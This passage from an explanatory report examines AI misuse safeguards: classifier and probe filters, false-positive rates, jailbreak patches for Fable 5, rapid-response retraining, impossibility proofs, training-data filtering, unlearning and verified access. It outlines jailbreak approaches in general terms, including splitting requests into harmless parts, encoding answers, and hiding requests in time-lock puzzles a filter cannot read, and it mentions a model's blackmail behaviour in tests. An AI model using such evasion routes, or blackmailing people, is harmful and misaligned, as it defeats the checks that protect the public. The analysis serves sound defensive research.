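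This improved protection but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. To reduce the cost, the researchers had a small classifier check all traffic and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the activations the main model has already computed, so it costs almost nothing. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those conversations the system combined two scores:

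final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The first stage can also be oversensitive without annoying users, since a flag there only triggers a second check.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack obtained more than five of eight forbidden answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

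| Version | Computing cost of the safeguards, compared with the old pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is the reduction in computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total added computing at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But in the researchers' own comparison, the 2025 version refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

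The evidence that the final system is harder to break is less conclusive. If testers had found high-risk vulnerabilities at the same rate as in the old pair, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, people of similar skill would need at least about 580 hours on average to find one. Bounty participants also found none in the two-stage system, but experts outside the bounty then found one with considerable effort and automated tools. The same could happen to the final system.

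### What a small error rate means at scale

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but popular services handle a very large number of requests. Suppose people send a service one million harmless requests a day and its classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them:

harmless requests blocked = 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

A classifier with a 1% false-positive rate that receives a million harmless requests a day wrongly blocks 10,000 of them, however few harmful requests there are. If attackers send 100 harmful requests that day and the classifier catches 99, fewer than 1% of the 10,099 blocked requests are harmful. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it would wrongly block only 500, and about one block in six would be correct. Even then, a single block would be weak evidence that a user meant harm.

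An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users the false positives affect. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the retrained classifier blocked 21.5% of harmless graduate-level biology questions. Since most people never ask such questions, a filter like that could have a very low refusal rate across all traffic and still often block harmless questions from biology students.

### The safety margin and the Fable 5 patch

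A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score above which requests are blocked. Suppose the bookshop's filter scores 1,000 questions from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to draw out a novel's ending, and 50 of them ask for one. Blocking everything above 80 might stop 40 of those 50, along with 5 harmless questions. Lowering the limit to 40 might stop 49 of the 50, but also 100 harmless questions, and the 95 additional harmless questions make up the safety margin.

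For Fable 5, Anthropic made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the model's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. A wide margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, because a technique that gets only slightly past the filter unlocks only work that is probably harmless. Anthropic says this is what happened with Amazon's technique.

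The margin overlaps heavily with the "low-risk dual use" category on Anthropic's list of cyber activities. The prohibited activities are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. They include hiding from security software, delivering malicious programs by email and attacking the systems that route internet traffic. High-risk activities include testing the security of factory control systems, telephone networks and payment systems. The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud without malicious software, cheating in games or automated copying of websites, though other filters cover some of these.

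On June 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a new cyber classifier trained to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Amazon had reported the jailbreak in the week of the June 9 launch, so the repair took about three weeks at most, including the review with the government. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

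The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging as benign, so these blocks are errors by its own standards, and it has promised to reduce them. The announcement does not include the size of the increase in false positives, or the number or variety of attempts behind the 99% figure. Those attempts could range from repeats of Amazon's prompts to a broad set of variations. US government researchers tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic did not report that anyone outside the company had measured the effect on programmers.

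This patch probably did little for security, since, by Anthropic's own evidence, other models could do the same work without a jailbreak. It may have been more useful in helping to get the export controls lifted, but it inconvenienced programmers whose debugging sessions were moved to a weaker model.

### Loosening the biology filters

By contrast, Anthropic soon loosened Fable 5's biology filters. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests showed that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. The company said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks.

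*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revised classifier that the company released in August 2026. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

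In Anthropic's testing, the change cut the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. People can now use Fable 5 to understand symptoms, interpret laboratory results and learn biology, and health professionals can use it for more clinical tasks. The filter still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remains unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

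Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests the old and new classifiers miss, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from more accurate classification and how much from letting more requests through. Raising the score needed to block a request reduces false positives but also lets through more harmful requests. Retraining on better examples can reduce both kinds of error, and the work on the rules and training data suggests that Anthropic achieved at least some of that. Running the same set of jailbreaks against both versions would show how much each contributed.

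### Retries and closed accounts

Even after a patch, the block rate alone doesn't determine how safe a service is, because an attacker can try again. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker with unlimited retries needs on average

1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 attempts

to get one request through. A program could make that many attempts in minutes. If the developer instead closes the account after three blocks, the attacker's chance of getting a request through first is

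1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

The account rule therefore adds a great deal of protection without changing the classifier. How long the protection lasts depends on how easily the attacker can open new accounts. With a 3% chance per account, an attacker would need about 34 accounts on average. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a verified identity, but a minor one if it requires only a new email address. The rule also does nothing against an attacker who finds a wording that the classifier consistently misses, because that attacker never triggers a block.

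False positives limit how strict such a rule can be. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, an ordinary user who sends 300 of them has about a 58% chance of being blocked at least three times and losing the account. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. It would be much higher for someone whose work regularly triggers the filter, such as a security researcher or a biologist. After its public challenge, Anthropic suggested investigating repeated blocks before closing an account. This would spare many of these users, but an attacker could keep trying until someone looked at the case.

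## Why narrow fixes may not hold

Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but someone could still find a different technique. The argument against relying on such repairs has four premises:

1. The capability stays in the model after the patch.
2. Many different inputs can reach it.
3. A patch covers inputs like those in the report.
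4. An attacker can see what the patch blocks and choose other inputs.

If all four are true, an attacker who keeps looking will eventually get through again. That could take ten minutes or several months, and a patch that delays attackers by months may be all the protection a developer needs. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how many other inputs exist, how much one patch covers and how hard the next jailbreak is to find.

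### The capability remains

Ordinary patches change a model's responses or its filters but leave its knowledge in place, so a user who gets past them may be able to use nearly all of the model's capabilities.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI. They used DeepSeek's official service to send it harmful requests about CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request made without a jailbreak, but three jailbreaks that needed little technical skill succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every subject. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

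One of the three jailbreaks was already public. Someone had shared it on social media as a way to bypass the safeguards of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. Using it took about 15 minutes of effort, compared with 45 and 150 minutes for the other two.

According to Struppek and colleagues, any updates DeepSeek had made to the safeguards did not address the public jailbreak. There is no sign that the company had trained the model or a filter against it, so the test can't show how long such a fix would have lasted. It does show that a new model can inherit an old weakness if nobody fixes it. DeepSeek could still add a filter to its own service, but it can't patch the copies of V4-Pro that people have already downloaded.

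### How many other ways in there are

Anyone can reword a working prompt in thousands of ways, so there are always many prompts that unlock a capability. The number of separate techniques matters more, because one patch may block all the rewordings of a single technique.

Some models clearly have many universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, 63 of FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks were universal, so someone trying attacks at random would need about 16 tries on average to find one. If the developer blocked only one of the 63, the average would still be about 16. If it blocked a family of 32 related attacks, the average would double to about 32.

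The number of jailbreak techniques that work on the best-protected models is unknown. UK AISI found more than one that could unlock GPT-5.6's cyber capabilities, while Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026.

A simple model shows why the number matters so much. Suppose a system has K separate weaknesses, and finding any particular one takes an average of 1,000 hours. An attacker needs only one of them, so

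average hours to the first discovery = 1,000 ÷ K

| Weaknesses left | Average hours to find one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 |
| 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 |

A developer that starts with 100 weaknesses and repairs 50 has only doubled the attacker's work. Repairing another 40 then multiplies that work by five. A series of narrow fixes can therefore seem useless for a long time before it makes a clear difference, provided that new weaknesses don't appear as fast as the developer repairs old ones. In practice, some weaknesses are easier to find than others, and testers usually find those first, so early repairs may help more than the table suggests.

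### How much one patch covers

A patch can block far more than the reported prompt. In a 2023 study, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against role-play attacks in general, but other kinds of jailbreak still worked.

Peng and colleagues measured this kind of coverage in their research on quick retraining, which they call rapid response. Their best filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions it had not seen, such as the same technique with an extra disguise, by 93.6%.

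Suppose a technique worked half the time before the patch. If the patch cut that rate by 99.6%, the technique would work 0.2% of the time, and an attacker would need about 500 attempts on average. With a 93.6% cut, it would work 3.2% of the time, and the attacker would need about 31. The patch still reduces the success of unseen variants, but an attacker who makes a small change needs far fewer attempts than one who doesn't.

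Retraining the filter worked much better with computer-written variations of the reported jailbreaks. Attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining without variations, and about 1.3% of the time after retraining with 1,000 variations of each technique. Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that it would refuse about as many harmless requests as before, so the filter had become better at telling jailbreaks from ordinary requests, not just stricter.

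The researchers prepared the altered versions in this experiment in advance. The results show that a patch can cover nearby variations, but not that it would stop someone who studies the patched filter and looks for a gap.

#### Rapid response in a commercial product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in commercial use at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a small classifier for screening chatbot traffic. When staff confirm that the classifier is missing a new jailbreak or a new harmful subject, they collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and other automated steps check these and retrain the classifier. One round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas doing the work by hand took 40 to 90 hours.

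Between April and June 2026 the company had to deal with 15 new threats, and the system closed 14 of them without further help. Ming and colleagues followed six in detail, dealing with them one at a time. They scored the classifier by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of blocked requests that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocked. A score of 100 means the classifier made no mistakes of either kind. The table lists the threats in the order the company dealt with them.

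| New threat | Score at the start | Just before its own round | Just after its own round | After all six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak using classical Chinese | 72.68 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.56 | 24.62 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 60.96 | 70.00 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 59.97 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
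| Jailbreak using role play | 84.13 | 87.33 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Jailbreak using mathematical symbols | 57.95 | 68.67 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

Retraining the classifier on some threats helped only a little against others. Five such rounds raised its score for mathematical symbols by about 11 points, but it detected that technique reliably only after being retrained on it. This supports the premise that a patch covers inputs like those in the report. An attacker with a new kind of disguise would have faced a classifier only slightly better than the original.

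But a patch held up well against other people's versions of the same technique. For each of the three jailbreaks, Ming and colleagues built a second test from a published attack that was not used in training. The final classifier scored between 92.36 and 97.08 on these tests. The patches also lasted, because each round retrained the classifier from scratch on all the examples the company had kept.

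At the start of the role-play round, the classifier wrongly blocked 66.87% of the harmless role-play requests in the test. Retraining on harmful and harmless requests in the same style cut this to 1.71%, while the classifier caught 97.70% of the harmful ones. A narrow fix need not make a service more annoying to use, as long as the training examples show what to allow as well as what to block.

The system failed to close only one threat, an attack in a language with little available text. The models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor, and staff took over after two failures. An attacker could look for other areas where a developer has trouble producing good examples. The system also handles only single messages and single exchanges, so these results don't show whether it could repair jailbreaks that develop over a long conversation.

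A developer also has to notice a failure before fixing it. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself only when a request looks unusual. AdaptiveGuard scored just 18.80 on misinformation about territory, because those requests looked like ordinary traffic and never triggered retraining.

Automatic repair also creates a new target. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can corrupt the examples such a system learns from. Partly for this reason, Sangfor still has a person confirm each threat before retraining begins.

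#### Passing the test that the patch was trained on

A developer can easily overestimate how much a patch covers if it tests the patch on cases like those used to build it. Kutasov and colleagues found this problem with a different kind of safety training. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests, and the model's blackmail rate on that test fell to nearly zero. In situations far from the training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained this way. In the researchers' experiments, training on cases similar to the test did not improve results on separate automated audits.

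Those experiments tested misbehaviour that the model began on its own, but jailbreaks pose the same measurement problem. Once a developer has trained a model on a set of cases, a good score on similar cases is little evidence of how it will handle different ones. Drawing on their experience building Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that a developer that relies only on computer-generated tests may build a defence that fits those tests too closely. They recommend regular attacks by human testers as well.

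### Attackers who adapt

The rapid-response experiments do not include attackers who see the patch and adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one. Their success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. A defence's score against a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against attackers who know how it works.

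UK AISI's work on GPT-5.6 comes closest to testing whether narrow fixes hold on a leading commercial product. Its testers could see more than an ordinary attacker could, but they found universal jailbreaks in every round, even after several rounds of repair by a well-funded developer.

Other results suggest that repairs and better designs can make adapting much slower. In UK AISI's biology tests, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Davies also reports that a jailbreak took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. The easier jailbreak is no use to someone who wants help with a pathogen, so a developer can concentrate its repairs on the most dangerous subjects.

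Adapting an attack on a hosted service also carries a risk. Each attempt leaves a record, and a developer that recognises a new technique can use the attacker's messages as examples for the next patch. The attacker may lose their account too. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model can experiment in private for as long as they like. According to Davies, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

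Even a quick repair can't take back answers an attacker already has. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response suits misuse in which each failure does little harm, because the developer has time to respond. It also works better when an attacker has to use a jailbroken model over a long period. The developer has many chances to interrupt a cyberattack that takes hundreds of steps, but may have none if the attacker needs only one accurate answer about a chemical weapon. Some attackers may first try a new jailbreak on something mild, such as getting the model to swear, which would give the developer an early warning.

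### Quick repairs and slow ones

Google says it has no disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

The rapid-response results support the objection when a filter can learn to recognise the technique. Sangfor's repairs took about a day, and Anthropic can often adjust a classifier in 1 to 10 days. Google's view fits weaknesses in the design of the safeguards better, such as the one that led Anthropic to replace its separate request and answer classifiers. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets graders raise the rating of jailbreaks that exploit "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

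A developer can both block the reported technique this week and redesign the safeguard over the following months. Google's argument is weakest as a reason to skip the immediate block.

### Limits in principle

Better filters might reduce the number of ways to reach a capability, but several mathematical results suggest that no filter could eliminate them all. These results rest on strong assumptions and concern what filters can guarantee, not how well they typically perform.

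#### Harmful aims in harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a person can sometimes split a harmful aim into parts that look harmless. Suppose a bookshop's AI assistant won't name the murderer in a novel with 16 suspects, but will discuss the characters. A customer can identify the murderer with four yes-or-no questions that each rule out half of the remaining suspects, because 2⁴ = 16. If the customer asks each question in a separate conversation, a filter that reads one conversation at a time finds only ordinary questions about a novel.

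The shop could prevent this by blocking almost every question about the characters, but then the assistant would be of little use to readers. It could also look at all of a customer's conversations together. Glukhov and colleagues recommend this kind of approach, in which developers treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely more on monitoring users and controlling access.

Someone who splits a harmful aim into separate questions usually has to know what the parts are and how to put them together. The method therefore offers more to experts than to novices, though experts need less help to begin with. It's also much less useful when putting the parts together is the hardest step.

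Glukhov and colleagues add two more formal results. One uses H. G. Rice's 1953 theorem that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have it or none do. A filter that always correctly classified a model's programs as harmful or harmless would need such a procedure. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and it rules out only a filter that is never wrong. An imperfect filter can still be useful, as antivirus software is despite a similar limitation.

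The other result is about filters that read only the model's answers. If the model can put its answer into any code the user chooses, any harmless-looking answer might be a harmful one in code. Without information about which codes the user can read, a filter has to either allow every answer or block every answer. The proof assumes the model can apply any code accurately. In this strict form, it doesn't cover filters that read the request together with the answer, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. Glukhov and colleagues also left out methods that examine a model's internal activations, such as the probe on Fable 5.

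#### Requests that a filter has no time to read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove that models can exist for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. Telling them apart would take more computing than such a filter has.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n:

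solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers doesn't speed up the calculation. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers that multiply to give n. For example, squaring 2 a hundred times with n = 77 gives 9. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can work out that four squarings give the same result. When n is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a quick way for an ordinary computer to find the shortcut from n alone.

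In one proof, an attacker hides a harmful request in a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in text that looks ordinary. The model has enough computing time to solve the puzzle and read the request. A filter with less computing time can't solve it, so it can't distinguish this text from ordinary text.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles are secure, as most cryptographers believe.
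- The filter has much less computing time than the model. This is realistic, since developers want filters to be cheap.
- The filter can't see the model's internal workings.
- The model looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and obeys what it finds. Ball and colleagues constructed a model that does this and accept that its behaviour is contrived.

They defend the last assumption by pointing out that attackers have exploited flaws that once seemed theoretical. In 2016, for instance, someone used such a flaw to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. This is a good reason not to ignore the theorem, but it isn't evidence that any commercial model behaves like the one in the proof.

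A second theorem covers filters on a model's answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only when the filter can't check for the harm directly. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. Instructions for making a known poison are much easier to recognise, so the theorem is less relevant to the answers that most jailbreaks are meant to obtain.

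Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters that stay outside the model. The theorems support this if safety means a guarantee that covers every possible model and attacker. They don't rule out a filter that stops nearly all real attackers or makes success difficult. They also don't rule out detectors that read the model's activations, though these would still need to be shown to work in testing. The proofs show that a filter can't be relied on to close every route to a capability, but they don't show how many routes a real product has or how hard these are to find.

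### Fixing a bug and moving a boundary

Suppose a hospital's records program has a flaw that lets an attacker take over the computer by entering a patient name longer than 100 characters. The programmer fixes it by making the program reject longer names. The fix covers every such name, including ones nobody has thought of, because the flaw was a missing length check and the program now has one. The programmer can test names of 100 and 101 characters, then read the code to confirm that nothing bypasses the check.

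Software repairs can fail too, for example if the programmer adds the check to one form and forgets another that stores names in the same way. But once every form has the check, the flaw is gone, and attackers gain nothing by entering a longer name or spelling it differently.

A jailbreak patch usually doesn't remove the dangerous capability, because the capability is not a mistake in the program. The developer wants the model to understand software flaws so that it can help people repair them. Anthropic illustrates its cyber safeguards with a diagram that arranges requests from harmless to harmful, with a boundary between those the classifier allows and those it blocks. A jailbreak gets a harmful request past the classifier. A patch moves the boundary so that the classifier blocks the reported requests, but the model is still able to answer them.

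Each change of this kind affects other requests. When Anthropic redrew the cyber boundary in June to block Amazon's technique, it also blocked more harmless coding, while its later change to the biology boundary allowed many more harmless questions. Better training examples can make the boundary more accurate, as the rapid-response results show, so that the classifier blocks fewer harmless requests and misses fewer harmful ones. But a boundary based only on the text cannot separate two people who send the same request to test a network's defences, one with the owner's permission and the other without.

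A hospital that installs the fix for the long-name flaw has nothing more to do about that flaw, but a developer that patches a jailbreak has to keep testing the patch. The developer can report how well the patch works against the technique and its known variations, as Anthropic did with its figure of more than 99%, but that figure may no longer hold once someone invents a new variation or the developer retrains the model.

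## Measures that act on the capability or on access to it

Besides patching jailbreaks, developers can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, try to remove it after training, limit who can use it, or hold back the whole model. GovAI's August 2026 review, *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, lists data filtering and access control among five current practices against extreme misuse.

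### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes documents about a dangerous subject before pretraining, because a user can't unlock knowledge that a model doesn't have. If a bookshop trained its assistant on detective novels with the last chapters removed, the assistant couldn't recall who the murderer was, even if a customer got past every refusal.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. Other open studies of filtering at the time used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

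The filter worked in two stages. First, a simple program searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this check and went straight into training. A small classifier then sorted the flagged documents, separating the unwanted material from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

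The researchers also tried a stricter version that dropped every document the word list flagged, without using the classifier. In the last phase of training, which uses more specialised text, this removed 9.36% of documents, compared with 4.96% with the classifier. The classifier would therefore have kept nearly half of the flagged documents. Wrongly removing documents loses the developer some useful training text, but it doesn't block any user's request.

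O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP biosecurity questions to measure what the models had learned. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on that test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading did not fall.

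These were small models, and the researchers stopped training them once they passed 50% on the original WMDP test. The results are good evidence that a filter can remove a narrow subject without damaging unrelated abilities, but weaker evidence about a frontier model that biologists use for professional research, where the filtered-out documents might matter more.

#### Putting the knowledge back

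O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models remained substantially resistant to learning it throughout the 10,000 steps of training. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps.

The whole attempt took about 17 hours on two AI chips, which many people could afford. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, but argue that suitable text would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make and contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The difficulty of getting such text may deter a small group, but probably not a government with its own specialists. Nobody has measured how much truly dangerous text an attacker would need.

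Filtering fails more simply when the question includes the information that was filtered out. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about biology.

The reply is that a person who already has the right document gains little from a model that repeats it. This is persuasive for looking up a single fact, but less so for a model that searches the web by itself, reads hundreds of papers and works out which ones matter, since finding and connecting the information may be the part a novice can't do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could make use of the weakness by keeping sensitive documents in a separate database and connecting it only for trusted users.

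By 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter harmful content out of their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had published precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

### Removing knowledge after training

A developer may recognise a danger only after the model is finished, and retraining it from scratch would be very expensive. Unlearning is an attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model and leave the rest intact. Some methods overwrite the knowledge with further training, while others change how the model handles the subject internally. Circuit breaking, a method of the second kind, trains the model so that text on the unwanted subject produces scrambled activations, while harmless text produces the same activations as before.

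O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well, and circuit breaking also stopped models from using information in the prompt. But after fine-tuning on an ordinary collection of Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering kept working. The articles weren't chosen to teach anything about biological weapons, so the knowledge must have still been in the circuit-broken models.

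O'Brien and colleagues cite several other studies with similar results, in which a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer undid unlearning and similar safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a model may reconstruct removed knowledge from related material that remains. Jain and colleagues (2023) proposed that these safeguards are easy to undo because fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a capability and rarely changes the capability itself. On this account, much apparent unlearning resembles refusal training, and further training can remove it in the same way.

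Researchers have tried several ways to make removal last:

- A method called TAR trains the model against simulated attempts to restore the knowledge. Later tests found that it still struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged other abilities.
- Lee and colleagues (2025) used distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing one, on filtered data. The new model never has the full knowledge to begin with, so there is less for an attacker to recover. They tested models of up to 500 million parameters, against no more than 500 steps of fine-tuning.
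- O'Brien and colleagues added false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping it would displace the truth. It did no better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test.

Distillation looks the most promising of the three, but the evidence comes from very small models. A developer would also need a separate specialised model for each kind of work, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as a drawback.

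Fine-tuning can easily restore unlearned knowledge, but it requires the model's weights or a service that lets customers retrain the model. A person who can only send messages to a hosted model has neither, so unlearning can still add some protection there. O'Brien and colleagues got their best overall results by combining unlearning with filtering, although none of their defences withstood every attack they tried.

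### Why these methods suit biology better than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents, such as a particular laboratory finding about a virus, rather than for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or trying to help with harmful requests. Two other studies filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and some of the resulting models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones.

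Skill at hacking also comes from a broad range of documents. A model that can write a large program, follow what each part does and notice mistakes already has most of what it needs to find a security flaw. In August 2026, OpenAI noticed large advances in coding and cybersecurity at the same time when it tested Astra, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer could delete every hacking manual from the training data and still end up with a model that is good at hacking. Deleting enough programming text to prevent this would ruin the model for ordinary programmers.

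The same ability serves defenders, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O’Shei, 2026) goes too far in claiming that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 nearly matched Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws but was far behind at exploiting them. A developer might therefore be able to weaken one skill more than the other, but both depend on understanding code.

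Biology also takes reasoning as well as facts. Anthropic's Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a simple virus shell used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The result suggests that as general reasoning improves, leaving particular facts out of the training data may protect less than it did in the 2025 experiments. It doesn't show whether a model trained on filtered data could have done the same.

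### Limiting access to verified users

If a developer can't remove a capability without ruining the product, it can restrict who uses that capability. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release generally. In June it let those partners move to Mythos 5 at less than half the price. It also planned a more systematic way for security organisations to apply.

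Its competitors have similar programmes, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, describes.

| Programme | Developer | What approved users get |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted |
| Daybreak Red | OpenAI | Advanced work such as simulating attacks, with GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first |
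| Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and investigating incidents |
| Fairwind | Google | Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026. Researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. A similar study in July with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced fewer than a fifth as many Linux exploits. Defenders can use such findings to fix the flaws, but criminals could use them to break into servers, which is the reason for checking users' identities.

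During verification, a developer can also ask an applicant for evidence that a network's owner has agreed to a test, which classifiers can't establish. Verification makes closing an account a stronger penalty too.

Approved users still need some supervision. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as one that OpenAI trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, so approval does not remove every safeguard. Large programmes are also harder to protect than small ones. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, and the organisations are independent. With N organisations,

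chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.99^N

For the 111 organisations that US officials had approved for Mythos, the chance would be about 67%. With the 50 or so that Anthropic added, it would be about 80%. The 1% figure for each organisation is invented, but the calculation shows why officials might object to a longer list even if every organisation on it looked respectable. A developer can reduce the damage by watching how each organisation uses the model and cutting off access quickly.

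#### Defenders left outside

Many defenders also want a longer list. The hospital administrator with the old program may work for an institution too small to be anyone's partner. O'Shei argues that restricted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while independent maintainers of open-source software cannot afford them. Those companies' products depend on the maintainers' code. When others gain access to equally capable models, the maintainers will face automated searches for flaws without having had the same tools.

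Developers can reply that excluded defenders benefit indirectly. When a Glasswing partner or OpenAI's researchers find a flaw in Linux and get it fixed, everyone who installs the update is safer. OpenAI is also letting more organisations and individual security researchers test Astra early for defensive work through Daybreak Blue.

The reply is strongest for famous projects such as Linux and Firefox, which attract partners' attention. It is weak for a small component maintained by two volunteers, which gets little help unless someone with access happens to examine it. Even accurate reports could overwhelm those volunteers if many arrive without tested fixes. Giving maintainers free access, or paying staff to write fixes, would answer the objection better than promising that benefits will eventually reach them.

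### Delaying or withholding a release

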